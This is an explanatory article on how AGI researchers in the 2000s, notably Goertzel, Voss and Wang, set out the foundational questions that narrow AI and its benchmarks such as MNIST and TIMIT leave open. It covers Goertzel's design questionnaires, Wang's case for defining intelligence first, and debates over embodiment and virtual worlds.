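# How research agendas for artificial general intelligence identify the foundational questions that narrow AI leaves open

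## Narrow AI, well-posed tasks and the return of general intelligence in the 2000s

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to make computers do things for which people need their minds. Most AI researchers work on one kind of problem at a time, such as recognising speech, playing chess or diagnosing disease. This research and the systems it produces are usually called narrow AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle many kinds of problem, including new ones, though researchers differ on the exact definition. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, the book that gave the research field its name, define it as a system that to some degree understands and controls itself, solves complex problems in varied settings, and learns to solve problems it did not know about when it was built.

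A research agenda is a published statement of the questions that a group thinks it must answer, usually in some order. In narrow AI the next question is often how to reduce the mistakes that the best system still makes on some test. AGI researchers have no test that they all accept, so they have had to work out for themselves what the open questions are. In the 2000s a small community of them wrote several lists of these questions, each by a different method. The lists are easier to follow if we know what kind of research this community was reacting against.

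### From thinking machines to separate problems

AI research began with the goal of general intelligence. In 1956, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Labs presented a proposal for a summer research project at Dartmouth College. *AI* (2006), an article in Dr. Dobb's Journal for the project's fiftieth anniversary, describes its purpose as creating truly intelligent machines.

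Some projects pursued general intelligence for decades. Pennachin and Goertzel's 2007 chapter *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* describes the best known. The General Problem Solver split a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until simple rules of thumb could handle each one. It solved the Towers of Hanoi and letter puzzles such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, but it did not learn. Cyc, which Doug Lenat began in the mid-1980s, was an attempt to write down all of common sense in formal logic. Japan's Fifth Generation project tried to integrate the components of intelligence through engineering. Pennachin and Goertzel judge that it failed because it was not based on a theory of how the mind works. They add that other researchers then drew the wrong lesson and gave up on integration.

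None of these projects reached human-like general ability. According to Pei Wang's online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, still updated), mainstream AI moved to domain-specific problems in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because researchers had recognised how hard the original problem was. Speech recognition was an early example. The Hearsay system of 1972 could process general speech, but its makers gave it chess as its task because chess has a well-defined syntax, semantics and vocabulary, according to the Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More*. A later program, Harpy, met a target set by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, to recognise 1,000 words by 1976.

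Such targets also helped restore funders' trust. In the 1960s, John Pierce of Bell Labs had attacked speech recognition and machine translation as glamorous fields with few results, and American funding for machine translation collapsed. By the mid-1980s AI as a whole was in a "funding winter". *Datasets*, a textbook chapter on the history of machine-learning data, describes how Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, found a way to fund research again. For a speech programme that began in 1986, he enlisted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to build shared collections of recordings, and he judged the programme by its scores on them. The chapter quotes the speech researcher Kenneth Ward Church, who calls the arrangement "glamour-and-deceit-proof". Funders could plot progress over time, and researchers who had at first objected to two tests a year ended up testing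 themselves every hour.

The narrower goals also brought better scientific practice. Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson, in *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, cite a standard AI textbook's favorable account of the change, in which researchers now build on existing theories, support their claims with theorems or experiments, and work on real applications instead of toy examples. Hitzler and Kühnberger (2009), in *Facets of Artificial General Intelligence*, count success on domain-specific problems among the reasons mainstream AI seldom returned to its original goal.

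### Shared data, a score and a ranking

Researchers call Wayne's way of working the common task framework. It has four steps.

1. An organiser publishes training data, that is, examples with the right answers attached.
2. The organiser fixes a metric, such as the percentage of wrong answers.
3. A referee keeps a second set of examples hidden, and runs every competitor's program on it.
4. The referee publishes the scores in order, and competitors study the leaders and try again.

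MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, is a small example. The task is to name the digit in an image of 28 by 28 pixels. There are 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, and the metric is the share of test images that a program gets wrong. Yann LeCun, who helped make the set, kept a ranking on his website. *Datasets* reproduces these entries, which date from February 1999. The last column is calculated from the size of the test set.

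| Method | Test error | Digits wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier (a weighted sum of the pixels) | 12.0% | 1,200 |
| The same, after straightening slanted digits | 8.4% | 840 |
| Nearest neighbours (copy the label of the most similar training images) | 5.0% | 500 |
| The same, after straightening | 2.4% | 240 |
| LeNet-5 (a neural network designed for images), no extra data | 0.95% | 95 |
| Boosted LeNet-4, with distorted copies of the digits added | 0.7% | 70 |

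Anyone can see from the table which changes helped, without arguing about theory. Straightening the digits, for example, halved the errors of the nearest-neighbour method. The linguist Mark Liberman observed that error rates in these evaluations fall by a roughly fixed percentage each year towards a floor that depends on the task and the quality of the data, and that most of the fall comes from many small improvements. Machine translation, fingerprint matching and the reading of printed text all advanced under versions of the same framework.

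Reliable scores depend mostly on keeping the test set hidden, because a program whose makers have seen the answers can score well without having learned anything that carries over to new cases. LeCun's ranking was informal and its test images were public, so it relied on good faith in a way the DARPA evaluations did not. This worry has grown since then. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) defends contests with an objective score, independent teams and a deadline as the best way to evaluate generative AI, and names leaked test data as the most important pitfall. Under its strict rule, test data counts as leaked once someone posts it online or sends it to a model.

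A benchmark's designers make some decisions before anyone competes on it. MNIST's makers started from two NIST collections, with training digits written by Census Bureau employees and test digits written by high-school students. They mixed the two collections and split the result into new training and test sets. This was reasonable, but it replaced the problem of learning from employees' digits and then reading students' digits with the easier one of learning from a mixture and then reading more digits from that mixture. Comparing entries in the ranking could not show whether this was the right problem to set, because every entry used the mixed data.

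### Well-posed tasks and foundational questions

A well-posed task has fixed inputs, a scoring rule and a way to tell when someone has solved it. A benchmark is a well-posed task that many researchers use to compare their systems. A higher score on an existing task would not settle a foundational question, often because the question is about what researchers should be scoring.

Wayne's programme produced the TIMIT speech collection, named after Texas Instruments and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which 630 speakers read ten sentences each. Raising accuracy on TIMIT is a well-posed task, since the recordings are fixed and a referee can count the mistakes, but what should count as understanding speech is a foundational question. One of the TIMIT sentences is "Don't ask me to carry an oily rag like that." A program could transcribe it perfectly without any way of telling that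 the speaker is refusing something. Perhaps understanding means being able to answer questions about the sentence, or to act on it by no longer giving the speaker oily rags. A researcher can turn either idea into a new test, and often should, but the score on that test will not show that it was the right idea to pick.

Foundational questions therefore matter in practice, and test scores bear on them. When a program does extremely well on a test and people still hesitate to credit it with the ability, either the test left something out or no result would have satisfied them. People in AI have long disputed which explanation is right. Wang and colleagues mention the habit of deciding that a task, such as chess or a quiz show, needs no intelligence as soon as a computer wins at it. Some people expect this habit to end with humans regarding their own minds as mere algorithms. Wang and colleagues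 instead think that the public has noticed a real difference between such programs and human thinking.

Their explanation starts with how researchers specify a problem. In the usual procedure, which the vision scientist David Marr made popular, a researcher first describes the problem as a function from inputs to desired outputs, then finds a fixed algorithm that computes it, then writes the program. The same input gets the same treatment every time. A person who meets the same problem twice may handle it differently the second time because of what has happened in between. If that kind of change is central to intelligence, writing the problem down as a fixed function excludes it from the start. Tests of learning do exist, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge work on transfer and lifelong learning, but they argue that these are features of one process and that studying them separately makes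 the work harder. Theirs is a position paper that reports no experiment, so the claim rests on argument.

Pennachin and Goertzel also ask whether solving subproblems in isolation contributes significantly to building general intelligence, a question that rankings do not address. Narrow AI researchers assume that it does. Pennachin and Goertzel agree to a certain extent, but they argue that the best way to build one ability by itself is often very different from the best way to build it inside a system that has all the others. If they are right, a field could improve every score it tracks and still produce parts that do not work together. Their argument draws on cognitive theory and practical experience, but they acknowledge in the same chapter that none of the general approaches in the book had yet been very successful as AGI, so there was no working integrated system with which to compare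 the parts.

### Complaints from inside the field

Leading AI researchers had voiced similar worries for decades, though the text that AGI researchers like to cite, *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (Newell, 1973), is about psychology. It contains the remarks of Allen Newell, a co-author of the General Problem Solver, as discussant at a symposium on the psychology of vision and thought. Newell admired the papers but could not see how they would ever add up. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying, from the moon illusion to memory for chess positions, and 24 either-or questions that framed their experiments, such as nature versus nurture or serial versus parallel processing. He caricatured this approach as a game of twenty questions, in which the scientist settles one yes-or-no question and goes on to the next. In practice, the questions were not getting settled.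 One finding about listening with both ears at once had prompted hundreds of papers since 1958, and a new explanation had just come out in *Science*.

Newell argued that a person can do the same task by several methods, but experimenters studied only a component or two and left open the control structure, the part of a program that determines which operation comes next. Without it, someone could always propose another method that fitted the data. He offered three remedies. Psychologists could build complete models that carry out the experimental task. They could take one complex task, such as chess, and make every study contribute to a full account of it. Or they could build a single program that does many different tasks, perhaps all the items of a standard intelligence test.

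Newell aimed his criticism at psychology, not AI. He wrote that in AI "we have the ingredients of accumulation", because new programs kept appearing that did everything their predecessors did and more. Wang nevertheless lists the paper as the argument for one of the main strategies in AGI research, in which designers settle the overall architecture before the modules. The criticism applies only partly to AI. Benchmarks solve one of the problems Newell saw in psychology, since a ranking settles which of two digit readers makes fewer mistakes. They do not solve the other, that good results on separate tasks fail to combine. A record on the TIMIT speech benchmark does not show how to join a speech recogniser to a chess player.

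Newell pursued the third remedy, the single program. *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015), a Mind Hacks blog post about the paper, describes how this led to Soar, a cognitive architecture (a fixed design of memories and processes meant to support all of a mind's abilities) that he worked on until his death in 1992. Pennachin and Goertzel thought that Soar had since been reduced to testing limited theories in cognitive science.

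Critics also named other causes. In a 1983 message as president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, John McCarthy wrote that AI had too little basic research relative to applied work, and that the ratio seemed lower than in older sciences (AAAI, 1983). In a 2000 interview quoted at the start of Goertzel and Pennachin's preface, Minsky complained that only a small community had concentrated on general intelligence and that AI had "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher, blamed how researchers reacted to failed predictions. In *How to Put the Pieces of AI Together Again*, Sloman (2006) wrote that they repeatedly decided they had been using the wrong tools or representations, moved in waves to new ones, and split into factions that knew little of one another.

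The most official of these statements came from another president of the association. In *(AA)AI More than the Sum of Its Parts*, Brachman (2006) reported the view that AI researchers had shared a vision 25 years earlier but had since split into loosely connected specialties with little interest in each other's work. He granted that this might be only partly true. He argued that intelligent behaviour comes from many components working together, none of them intelligent in isolation, and he worried that a field divided by component had nowhere to study how they interact. How they interact is a foundational question in the sense above, because each specialty's scores can rise while nobody works on it. Brachman wanted AI to return to systems integration, architecture and grand challenges, and he saw some promise in large projects already under way. None of these critics measured the decline.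 They described what they saw from senior positions, and they agreed more about what was wrong than about how to fix it.

### A name, a workshop and a journal

Wang dates the return of general-purpose research to roughly 2004 to 2007, both inside and outside mainstream AI. The group that called its subject AGI came mostly from outside. According to Wang, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin started compiling their book in 2001 and it came out in 2006, though the copyright page is dated 2007 and the editors describe three years of work. Around 40 researchers attended a workshop on AGI in 2006. The community held its first conference in 2008, started a journal in 2009, and also set up a society. Wang explains that it created these separate institutions because mainstream AI did not widely accept the idea of studying intelligence as a whole.

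Goertzel and Pennachin wrote that the work had no name before their book, although Wang allows that others may have used the term "artificial general intelligence" earlier. They excluded narrow AI, as well as purely theoretical work that gave no technical detail about how to build anything. They also rejected the rival label "human-level intelligence", because human abilities are so uneven that the phrase has no clear meaning for a machine that does not resemble a person. The contributors' approaches still varied widely, and included Wang's reasoning system, Hugo de Garis's evolved neural circuits, Jürgen Schmidhuber's programs that rewrite themselves, and Marcus Hutter's mathematical account of an ideal agent.

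AGI research had a poor reputation. Pennachin and Goertzel complained that people treated it like the design of perpetual motion machines. They replied that physics all but rules out such machines, whereas nothing known to science rules out AGI, which made it "merely an engineering problem". This is hard to reconcile with the preface to the same volume, which concedes that general intelligence "is not a fully well-defined term", because engineers usually work from a specification. In a chapter of the workshop proceedings, Wang and Goertzel also replied to common objections, including that general intelligence does not exist, that existing AI already covered the subject, and that it was too early to start.

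Some sympathisers also had doubts. Hitzler and Kühnberger argued in 2009 that the time for AGI had come, but found that each of the new learning methods and reasoning systems that might serve it covered a single aspect of intelligence, as those of classical AI had. In their view, this made architectures that integrate these aspects more important. According to Wang, the people who came together in these years agreed that intelligence is one thing with many aspects, but had no consensus on how to define AGI or how to achieve it. Pennachin and Goertzel wrote that the approaches of the book's contributors contradicted one another so much that many of them had to be wrong on important points.

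## Ben Goertzel's questions for designers of general systems, 2002 and 2008

AGI researchers' designs often contradicted one another, so one way to find the open questions was to ask every designer the same questions and see where the answers differed or were missing. Ben Goertzel prepared to do this in May 2002, while he and Pennachin were compiling their book. His *Questions about any Would-Be AGI System* (Goertzel, 2002) lists questions that he hoped would help researchers compare their approaches.

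### The 2002 list

The list has 139 numbered items under 27 headings. They fall into seven groups.

| Subject | Goertzel's headings | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system stores | Knowledge Representation, Memory, Specialized Data Types, Specialized Cognitive Components, Causality, Belief Systems | 56 | How does it represent the strength of a belief? |
| Where its knowledge comes from | Knowledge Acquisition, Experiential Learning | 4 | "Can information be extracted from text?" |
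| Thinking and learning | Reasoning, Procedure Learning, Special Cognitive Processes, Concept Formation, Creativity | 19 | "By what methods are new concepts formed?" |
| Senses and language | Perception, Linguistics | 13 | How does it combine sight with hearing? |
| What directs it | Attention Allocation, Goals, Internal Sensation | 9 | Can it change the goals it started with? |
| The system as a whole | Integration, High-Level Structures, Mind and Reality, Personality, Evolution | 20 | "How does action guide perception?" |
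| Engineering | Distributed Processing, Computation Theory, Implementation, Parameters | 18 | How much memory would human-level intelligence need? |

Many of the items look simple but are hard to answer well. One is how a system represents hypothetical knowledge, and Goertzel's example is "Pei believes the Earth is flat". A program that stores this sentence carelessly will itself believe the Earth is flat. Another item uses the sentence "Every boy loves a girl", which could mean that all the boys love the same girl or that each loves a different one, so the system needs a way to record which is meant. Test scores would not settle most of these questions, because two systems could do equally well on a test and store their beliefs in completely different ways.

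The questions also vary greatly in scope. Goertzel asked whether a design can save its knowledge in XML, a standard file format, and how it creates fundamentally new ideas. He did not rank the questions or ask how anyone would tell whether the finished system was intelligent.

Goertzel warned readers that the list was incomplete and "certainly a bit biased toward my own AGI approaches and interests", although he had tried to limit the bias. He wanted readers to suggest important questions he had left out, and was less interested in hearing that a question did not apply to someone's system. Once the list had grown, he planned to answer the questions for Novamente, the AI system he was building, and then try to get answers from other designers.

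Neither Goertzel nor anyone else seems to have published a set of answers. The nearest thing from the time is a message, dated the same day as Goertzel's list, by Stephen Reed of Cycorp, the company behind the Cyc database of common sense. Reed (2002) was replying to a member of an online forum who had asked about Cycorp's work. He said that Cyc had over 100,000 terms, over 10,000 relationships, more than a million facts and a program for deducing new facts from old ones. It did not yet have reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), goal-directed behaviour, tasks that it started itself, or a robust understanding of ordinary language. Goertzel's list helps expose the gap, because this description supplies plenty under Knowledge Representation and almost nothing under Goals or Procedure Learning. Cycorp's researchers did not think the gap was fatal, since they expected to extend Cyc's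 vocabulary until it could describe and then govern its own behaviour.

Goertzel later compared systems himself. The announcement for an October 2008 talk, *Contemporary Approaches to Engineering Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2008), lists the systems to be reviewed as Soar, Cyc, two newer architectures called PolyScheme and LIDA, and his own open-source project, OpenCog. Such a review is easier to finish than a questionnaire, but it doesn't let the designers answer for themselves.

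### Two designs and one group of questions

We can still try out the method, because other writings from these years happen to answer some of the questions. Peter Voss was building a prototype at Adaptive A.I. Inc. He explained its design in August 2002 in *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002), a chapter for the book that Goertzel and Pennachin were editing, though he was not replying to the list. *Post-Embodied AI* (Goertzel, 2004) gives a loose, non-technical account of Novamente. The four questions about where a system's knowledge comes from make a good test, because Voss and Goertzel both cared a lot about them.

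| Question | Voss's design | Novamente |
|---|---|---|
| How can experts give it knowledge? | A trainer teaches it names and commands while it runs. Nobody loads a database. | People load databases such as Cyc, or tell it facts in simple English. |
| Can it get information from text? | Not yet. Language comes after animal-level abilities. | Yes, from simple English, with a person correcting its mistakes. |
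| What environment does it work in? | A two-dimensional virtual world, through simulated senses and actions. | It controls a simple agent with a body, and also uses conversation and databases. |
| Who instructs it, and how? | Human trainers, plus its own exploration. | People teach it in English, and it also learns from its body. |

The main disagreement is about whether people should put knowledge into the system directly. Voss argued that they should not, because the mark of general intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and skills, and a designer who loads millions of facts is mostly wasting effort on things the system could learn by itself. His prototype keeps everything it learns in one network of patterns. It compares each new sensory pattern with those it has stored. If the new pattern is within a certain tolerance of a stored one, it merges them. Otherwise it stores the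 new pattern separately, and it later deletes patterns that turn out to be unimportant. A concept is a range of values for each feature, such as size or colour, and the range can shift with the context.

In a part of the chapter that he wrote with Shane Legg, Voss also criticised Novamente directly. Novamente combined a network in which activity spreads from item to item with formal structures for logical, causal and spatial relations. Voss and Legg objected that the designers had written much of the meaning into these structures by hand. This leads to the symbol grounding problem, because it is hard to see how the word "cat" means anything to a program that has never seen or touched a cat and connects the word only to other words.

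Goertzel accepted much of this. He wrote that a person's idea of an apple includes facts that nobody would think to write down, such as how apple stems curve or how the bitterness of an unripe apple compares with that of other fruit. Even the word "in" is hard to define. Cyc had 14 formal senses of it, and he thought none quite captured its meaning. A system with a body could instead store thousands of examples of one thing being in another, along with patterns it found among them. Its formal definitions would rest on this much larger base of experience.

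However, Goertzel did not conclude that loading knowledge was useless. He gave an example from work on Novamente in which someone tells the system, "Ben just gave Izabela the red ball."

1. Novamente turns the sentence into its own internal format, a set of nodes and links.
2. To work out that Izabela now has the ball, it needs the rule that after X gives Y to Z, Z has Y.
3. Cyc contains this rule, but in such a different form that Novamente has to do a lot of reasoning to connect it to the sentence.
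4. If someone types the rule in plain English, Novamente converts it in the same way as it converted the first sentence, and the two match almost immediately.

Goertzel concluded that a large collection of common sense written in simple English would be more useful to him than Cyc. He expected teaching by conversation alone to be painfully slow, and thought such a database would speed it up.

Voss and Goertzel agreed that a system needs experience, but disagreed about whether knowledge without experience behind it helps or gets in the way. This question, which came out of four items on a list of 139, is more precise than the ones they started with, and an experiment could settle it. Someone could train the same system twice, once with the database and once without it, and compare the results. Neither man based his case on such a comparison.

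Another of Voss's answers shows how this kind of work differs from narrow AI. He planned to test his prototype on simulated tasks. In one, the system monitors a building and learns what is normal through exposure alone. A trainer shows it examples of minor disturbances, and it must treat anything else as an alarm. In another, it controls a movable eye and learns to name at least a hundred objects, and in a third it explores a maze full of helpful and harmful things. Voss admitted that other programs had done all of these tasks many times. He wanted to know whether one system could do them all without task-specific programming. A maze score would not show this, because a program built only for mazes could get the same score.

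### Whose theory is in the questions?

One obvious weakness of a questionnaire is that its author decides what to ask about. Goertzel's list has nine items on language and seven on reasoning. Voss thought that language and logic need no basic mechanisms of their own and would grow out of the same abilities that animals have. If he had filled in the questionnaire, he would have left many of these questions blank. A reader could easily mistake the blanks for holes in his design, when they reflect what he himself called a controversial claim about what a mind is made of. Goertzel expected some questions not to apply to some systems, but he said he was less interested in hearing about those cases. I think this was a mistake in his method, because those replies would have shown him where other people's theories differed most from his.

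A design by Jürgen Schmidhuber would have left even more of Goertzel's questions unanswered. Goertzel described it in 2004 as starting from an almost trivial program that becomes intelligent by repeatedly changing itself. The designer of such a system cannot know in advance how it will represent concepts internally. Goertzel's questions partly allow for this, since one is about which structures the designer writes into the code and which should emerge while the system runs.

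Goertzel's questions also reflect his own theory. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2021) reviews decades of his work on what he calls a patternist philosophy of mind, and says that he used these ideas to guide a series of software systems. On the 2002 list, he asks whether a design has one hierarchy for perception and another for movement, and how they connect. This is close to the dual network, an idea from his books of the 1990s. He also asks how a belief system preserves itself over time, which assumes that beliefs form such systems. Voss wrote that his own network somewhat resembled the dual network, so the comparison above was between two people who already agreed about a lot.

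Other people's questions may have added a second theory alongside Goertzel's without making the list more neutral. An AI blog reproduced the start of *Questions about any Would-Be AGI System* (2004) in a version with 12 items under Knowledge Representation, while the longer version has 28. Most of the 16 extra items describe features of a formal knowledge base, such as hierarchies of terms and a way to withdraw conclusions when the facts behind them change. Several match features that Reed listed for Cyc on the same day, including the phrase "fuzzy lexical terms". Someone who knew Cyc well, possibly Reed, probably suggested them.

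The method is still useful despite this bias, since comparing Voss and Novamente revealed a real disagreement. But a questionnaire works best on designs that share its author's basic assumptions, and it is much less useful for questioning those assumptions.

### The big questions of 2008

Six years later, in March 2008, Goertzel presented a much shorter list in the opening talk at AGI-08 in Memphis, the community's first conference. Goertzel (2007) had estimated that at least 50 of the 2,000 people at a typical AI conference were interested in discussing human-level intelligence, whereas five years earlier there had been no sessions on it. Someone in the audience at the 2008 talk photographed his slides and typed out the text on Flickr. Goertzel said that narrow AI had many real achievements but broke down outside its own area. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, could beat people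 only until someone changed the rules. He thought that hardware was no longer the problem and that nobody was close to agreeing on the right path. He then presented a series of "Big Questions", of which the photographs show seven.

1. **What is a workable cognitive cycle?** A cognitive cycle is the loop in which a system takes in information, decides what to do and acts.
2. **Can a general way of representing knowledge be a good enough basis for creating specialised ones?** A system might store everything as logical statements, for example, and build itself a map when it needs to find its way around.
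3. **Must an AGI learn language entirely by itself?** The alternative was to give it help from dictionaries and similar resources, statistical language processing and commonsense databases.
4. **What must a world be like for an AGI to develop in it?**
5. **Can logic be the basis for learning to perceive and move,** beyond toy problems?
6. **How does learning in neural networks relate to abstract mathematical models of learning?**
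7. **Can several AI algorithms, designed to work together, control each other's combinatorial explosions?** A combinatorial explosion happens when the number of possibilities grows too fast to search. A planner that chooses among 10 actions at each of 10 steps faces 10 billion plans. If another part of the system can rule out all but three actions at each step, only 59,049 plans are left.

A designer could answer most of Goertzel's 2002 questions by describing a system, but the 2008 questions are about what any system would need, so describing one design is not enough. For example, in 2002 he asked how a design parses noun phrases and sentences, which assumes the design has a parser. In 2008 he asked whether the system needs to be given linguistic tools at all. Language models, which learned from huge amounts of raw text, later provided much of the answer.

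His theory still appears in another slide, which quotes his claim in *The Hidden Pattern* that the most intelligent systems are those whose main parts make each other act more intelligently. The seventh question is whether engineers can build systems that work this way. It leaves little room for the possibility that a single algorithm could be enough.

### What kind of world does an AGI need?

In 2002 Goertzel gave the environment only one question, second from the end. Two years later he cared about it more, arguing that a body in a world gives words meaning and gives a mind somewhere to practise thinking. Children learn to reason about space, time, plans and other people by dealing with them every day. AI planning programs were better than most adults at scheduling a factory, where everything is well defined, but worse than a young child when the situation was vague. Goertzel thought the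 child's skills were too subtle to program, so a system would have to learn them.

Goertzel and Voss both preferred simulated worlds to robots. Goertzel admitted that simulations were less rich than reality, but he had noticed that robotics projects tend to get stuck on engineering and never reach the work on thinking. Voss added that people such as Helen Keller became highly intelligent with very limited senses. Novamente followed this plan. At AGI-08, Goertzel and seven colleagues presented a method for teaching virtual animals in Second Life, an online world where people control characters. He gave a similar demonstration at the Singularity Summit in 2009, with a virtual dog and two female characters whom Brazilian programmers controlled. A blogger for The New Atlantis (2009) called it a weirdly low-level problem for such a grand event. The Singularity Institute, where Goertzel was director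 of research, also planned tests in virtual worlds.

Teaching tricks to a virtual dog leaves open what a world must contain for human-like intelligence to develop. In January 2009 Goertzel tried to answer this more directly in a draft paper, sent to an AGI mailing list, that set out requirements for such a world and proposed a design. A reader who signed himself Ben replied with a different approach. He linked to papers on Comirit, a commonsense reasoning system that Benjamin Johnston had presented at AGI-08, so he was almost certainly Johnston. He built everything out of beads, small points with mass, heat and colour. Beads with stiff joins make a solid, which can snap, and beads that attract and repel their neighbours make a liquid. He could add new laws of physics one at a time, and simulate heat only when the agent was near a fire or a fridge.

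Johnston wanted his beads to be a model that an agent in the real world could use in its head to predict what would happen next, whereas Goertzel wanted a world for an agent to grow up in. Both had to decide which parts of physics matter for common sense, and both decided by thinking about it. Johnston said he had not had the time or resources to explore different laws of physics.

Later researchers, with far more computing power, have shown that programs can learn a lot in virtual worlds. Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*, describe Dreamer, which combines the two ideas. It learns to predict the results of its actions in a simulated world, then practises on its own predictions. With the same settings, it learned more than 150 tasks. In Minecraft, it learned to find diamonds without examples of human play, though the researchers rewarded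 it for milestones along the way. However, it started from nothing on each task, so the general method produced specialised agents.

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, also from 2025, can follow instructions in many 3D games, including some it was not trained on. Much of this generality comes from Gemini, a model that had learned from a huge amount of text and other data before it entered any game. SIMA 2 therefore looks more like what Goertzel in 2004 called a post-embodied mind, which has a body but also knows many things it did not learn through that body, than like a mind that grew up in a virtual world. Neither project tested which features a world must have. Testing this would require raising the same learner in worlds that differ in one respect at a time, such as whether things can break or whether there is anyone else to talk to, and seeing which abilities fail to appear.

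## Pei Wang's case for defining intelligence first

A questionnaire like Goertzel's works best for designers who already share an idea of what a mind is. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, thought researchers should state that idea first and work out the questions from it. In his 1990s doctoral thesis on NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, he had defined intelligence, asked what a computer would need to meet the definition, and designed a program to fit.

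### Four questions in order

Wang listed four questions that every AI researcher needs to answer in his outline of a seminar talk he gave in Shanghai in June 2007. He was using "AI" in its original, general sense.

1. What is AI, accurately specified?
2. Is it possible to build it as specified?
3. If so, what is the most efficient way to do it?
4. Even if we know how, should we?

Researchers have to define AGI before they can say whether it is possible. For example, AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent, and no computer can run it exactly. Anyone who defines AGI as AIXI must therefore accept that it cannot be built and ask instead how closely it can be approximated. If AGI means passing for a human in conversation, researchers can find out whether it is possible by trying.

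Wang reported in 2007 that most AI researchers believed that AI was possible and that they should build it, so they disagreed mainly about what to build and how. Whether to build it has become more contentious since then. In his online introduction to AGI, last updated in February 2026, Wang accepts that many crucial safety problems remain open but argues that solving them requires faster AGI research. This follows only if faster research makes systems safer at least as quickly as it makes them more capable, and he gives no evidence for that in the introduction.

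Researchers also need some way to choose between definitions. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Wang distinguishes a dictionary definition, which describes how people already use a word, from a working definition, which sets a goal. The dictionary definition of AI is whatever AI researchers have been doing. It can help a conference reviewer decide whether a paper belongs, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to build.

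Wang borrows four requirements for a working definition from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who set them out in 1950 before defining probability. The definition should be similar to ordinary usage, exact, fruitful for research, and simple. A definition of intelligence that excluded the average person or included a program for sorting lists would be too far from ordinary usage. One that relied on words like "mind" or "consciousness" would not be exact, because those words are just as hard to define.

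The requirements can conflict, and Wang acknowledges that researchers weigh them subjectively. Two careful researchers could therefore follow his method, choose different definitions and reach different open questions. He thinks this has already happened across the field.

### Five things to imitate

Wang's *What Do You Mean by "AI"?*, presented at the AGI-08 conference, distinguished five typical definitions of AI. Everyone wants a computer that resembles the human mind, but people disagree about which similarities matter. His 2019 article expressed the differences in simple notation. A person or a computer has a series of inputs P, of internal states S and of actions A, and each definition requires a match between different parts of these. The examples below are mostly from his online introduction.

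| Target | What has to be similar | Example | Wang's main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | P, S and A, so the machine goes through the same changes as a brain | Hierarchical Temporal Memory, a model of the brain's cortex | Intelligence may not need all the biological detail |
| Behaviour | P and A, whatever happens inside | The Turing Test, ChatGPT | Human behaviour also depends on human bodies and cultures |
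| Capability | Some particular problems and their solutions | IBM's Watson, the Go program AlphaGo | Nobody can say which problems require intelligence |
| Function | The rule that turns one input into one output | Soar | Functions that researchers build separately do not fit together |
| Principle | The rule that turns the whole history of inputs into the whole course of action | AIXI, NARS | One theory may not explain every aspect of intelligence |

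Function and principle are easy to confuse. A friend who needed five minutes to solve a riddle yesterday may answer it immediately today. Wang and colleagues argued that a fixed function leaves out this kind of change. A rule that maps her whole history to her actions can represent it, because her history now includes yesterday's riddle.

According to Wang, progress towards one target does not necessarily mean progress towards another. Even a perfect simulation of a human brain, for example, would need a human body and human experience to behave like a person. He compares the targets to views of Mount Lu in a poem by Su Shi, where the mountain looks like a range from one side and a cliff from another, and combining the views would not make the mountain. He concludes that the five are separate research fields that share the name "AI" for historical reasons.

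The first part of this is convincing. AlphaGo was a huge advance in capability at one game, but neuroscientists learned little from it about the structure of the brain. The conclusion that there are five separate fields is harder to accept. Wang classifies ChatGPT under behaviour, but the OpenAI description of GPT-4 that he quotes emphasises its scores on professional and academic exams, which are measures of capability. Progress towards one target can evidently bring progress towards another, though it isn't guaranteed to.

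The choice of target also affects which questions make sense, such as whether machines could become superintelligent (far more intelligent than any human). If intelligence means the set of problems a system can solve, Wang thinks superintelligence is possible or even inevitable, because that set keeps growing for machines and stays roughly the same for people. If intelligence means following certain principles, he sees no higher level to reach. A machine built on those principles might be better than we are at solving certain problems, but he expects it to remain comprehensible, since we would already understand the principles.

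This is too quick, because knowing a system's principles may not be enough to predict what it will do, which is what matters to someone worried about losing control of AI. The engineers who built Deep Blue understood how it searched for moves, but they could not have beaten it at chess. Prediction would be especially hard for the kind of system Wang wants, because he says it may treat the same problem differently each time.

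### Adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources

Wang's own definition, which falls under principle, describes intelligence as the ability of an information-processing system to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge ...". Knowledge is insufficient when the system does not know a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and resources are insufficient when it knows one but lacks the computing resources to run it. Most of the difficult problems in a person's life are like this. Wang breaks the condition into three requirements, each of which gives a designer a question to answer.

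The system must be finite, with roughly constant speed and memory. It cannot keep everything, so the designer has to work out what it should forget. Wang (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a position paper for a symposium on cognitive science, pointed out that a computer short of space has to delete some things to make room for others, and that it can find what matters more easily if the rest is harder to reach, even though people often call perfect memory an advantage of computers. The system need not forget at the same rate as a person.

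The system must also work in real time. New tasks arrive while it is busy with old ones, and some are more urgent than others. A correct answer that comes too late may be worthless. How should the system divide its time among tasks, and how can it stop halfway through one and still have a useful result?

Finally, the system must be open, so that people can tell it or ask it anything in a form it can read, including things its designer never thought of. Some of this input will contradict its existing beliefs. In standard logic, a contradiction implies every statement, so the designer needs a kind of reasoning that can handle contradictions.

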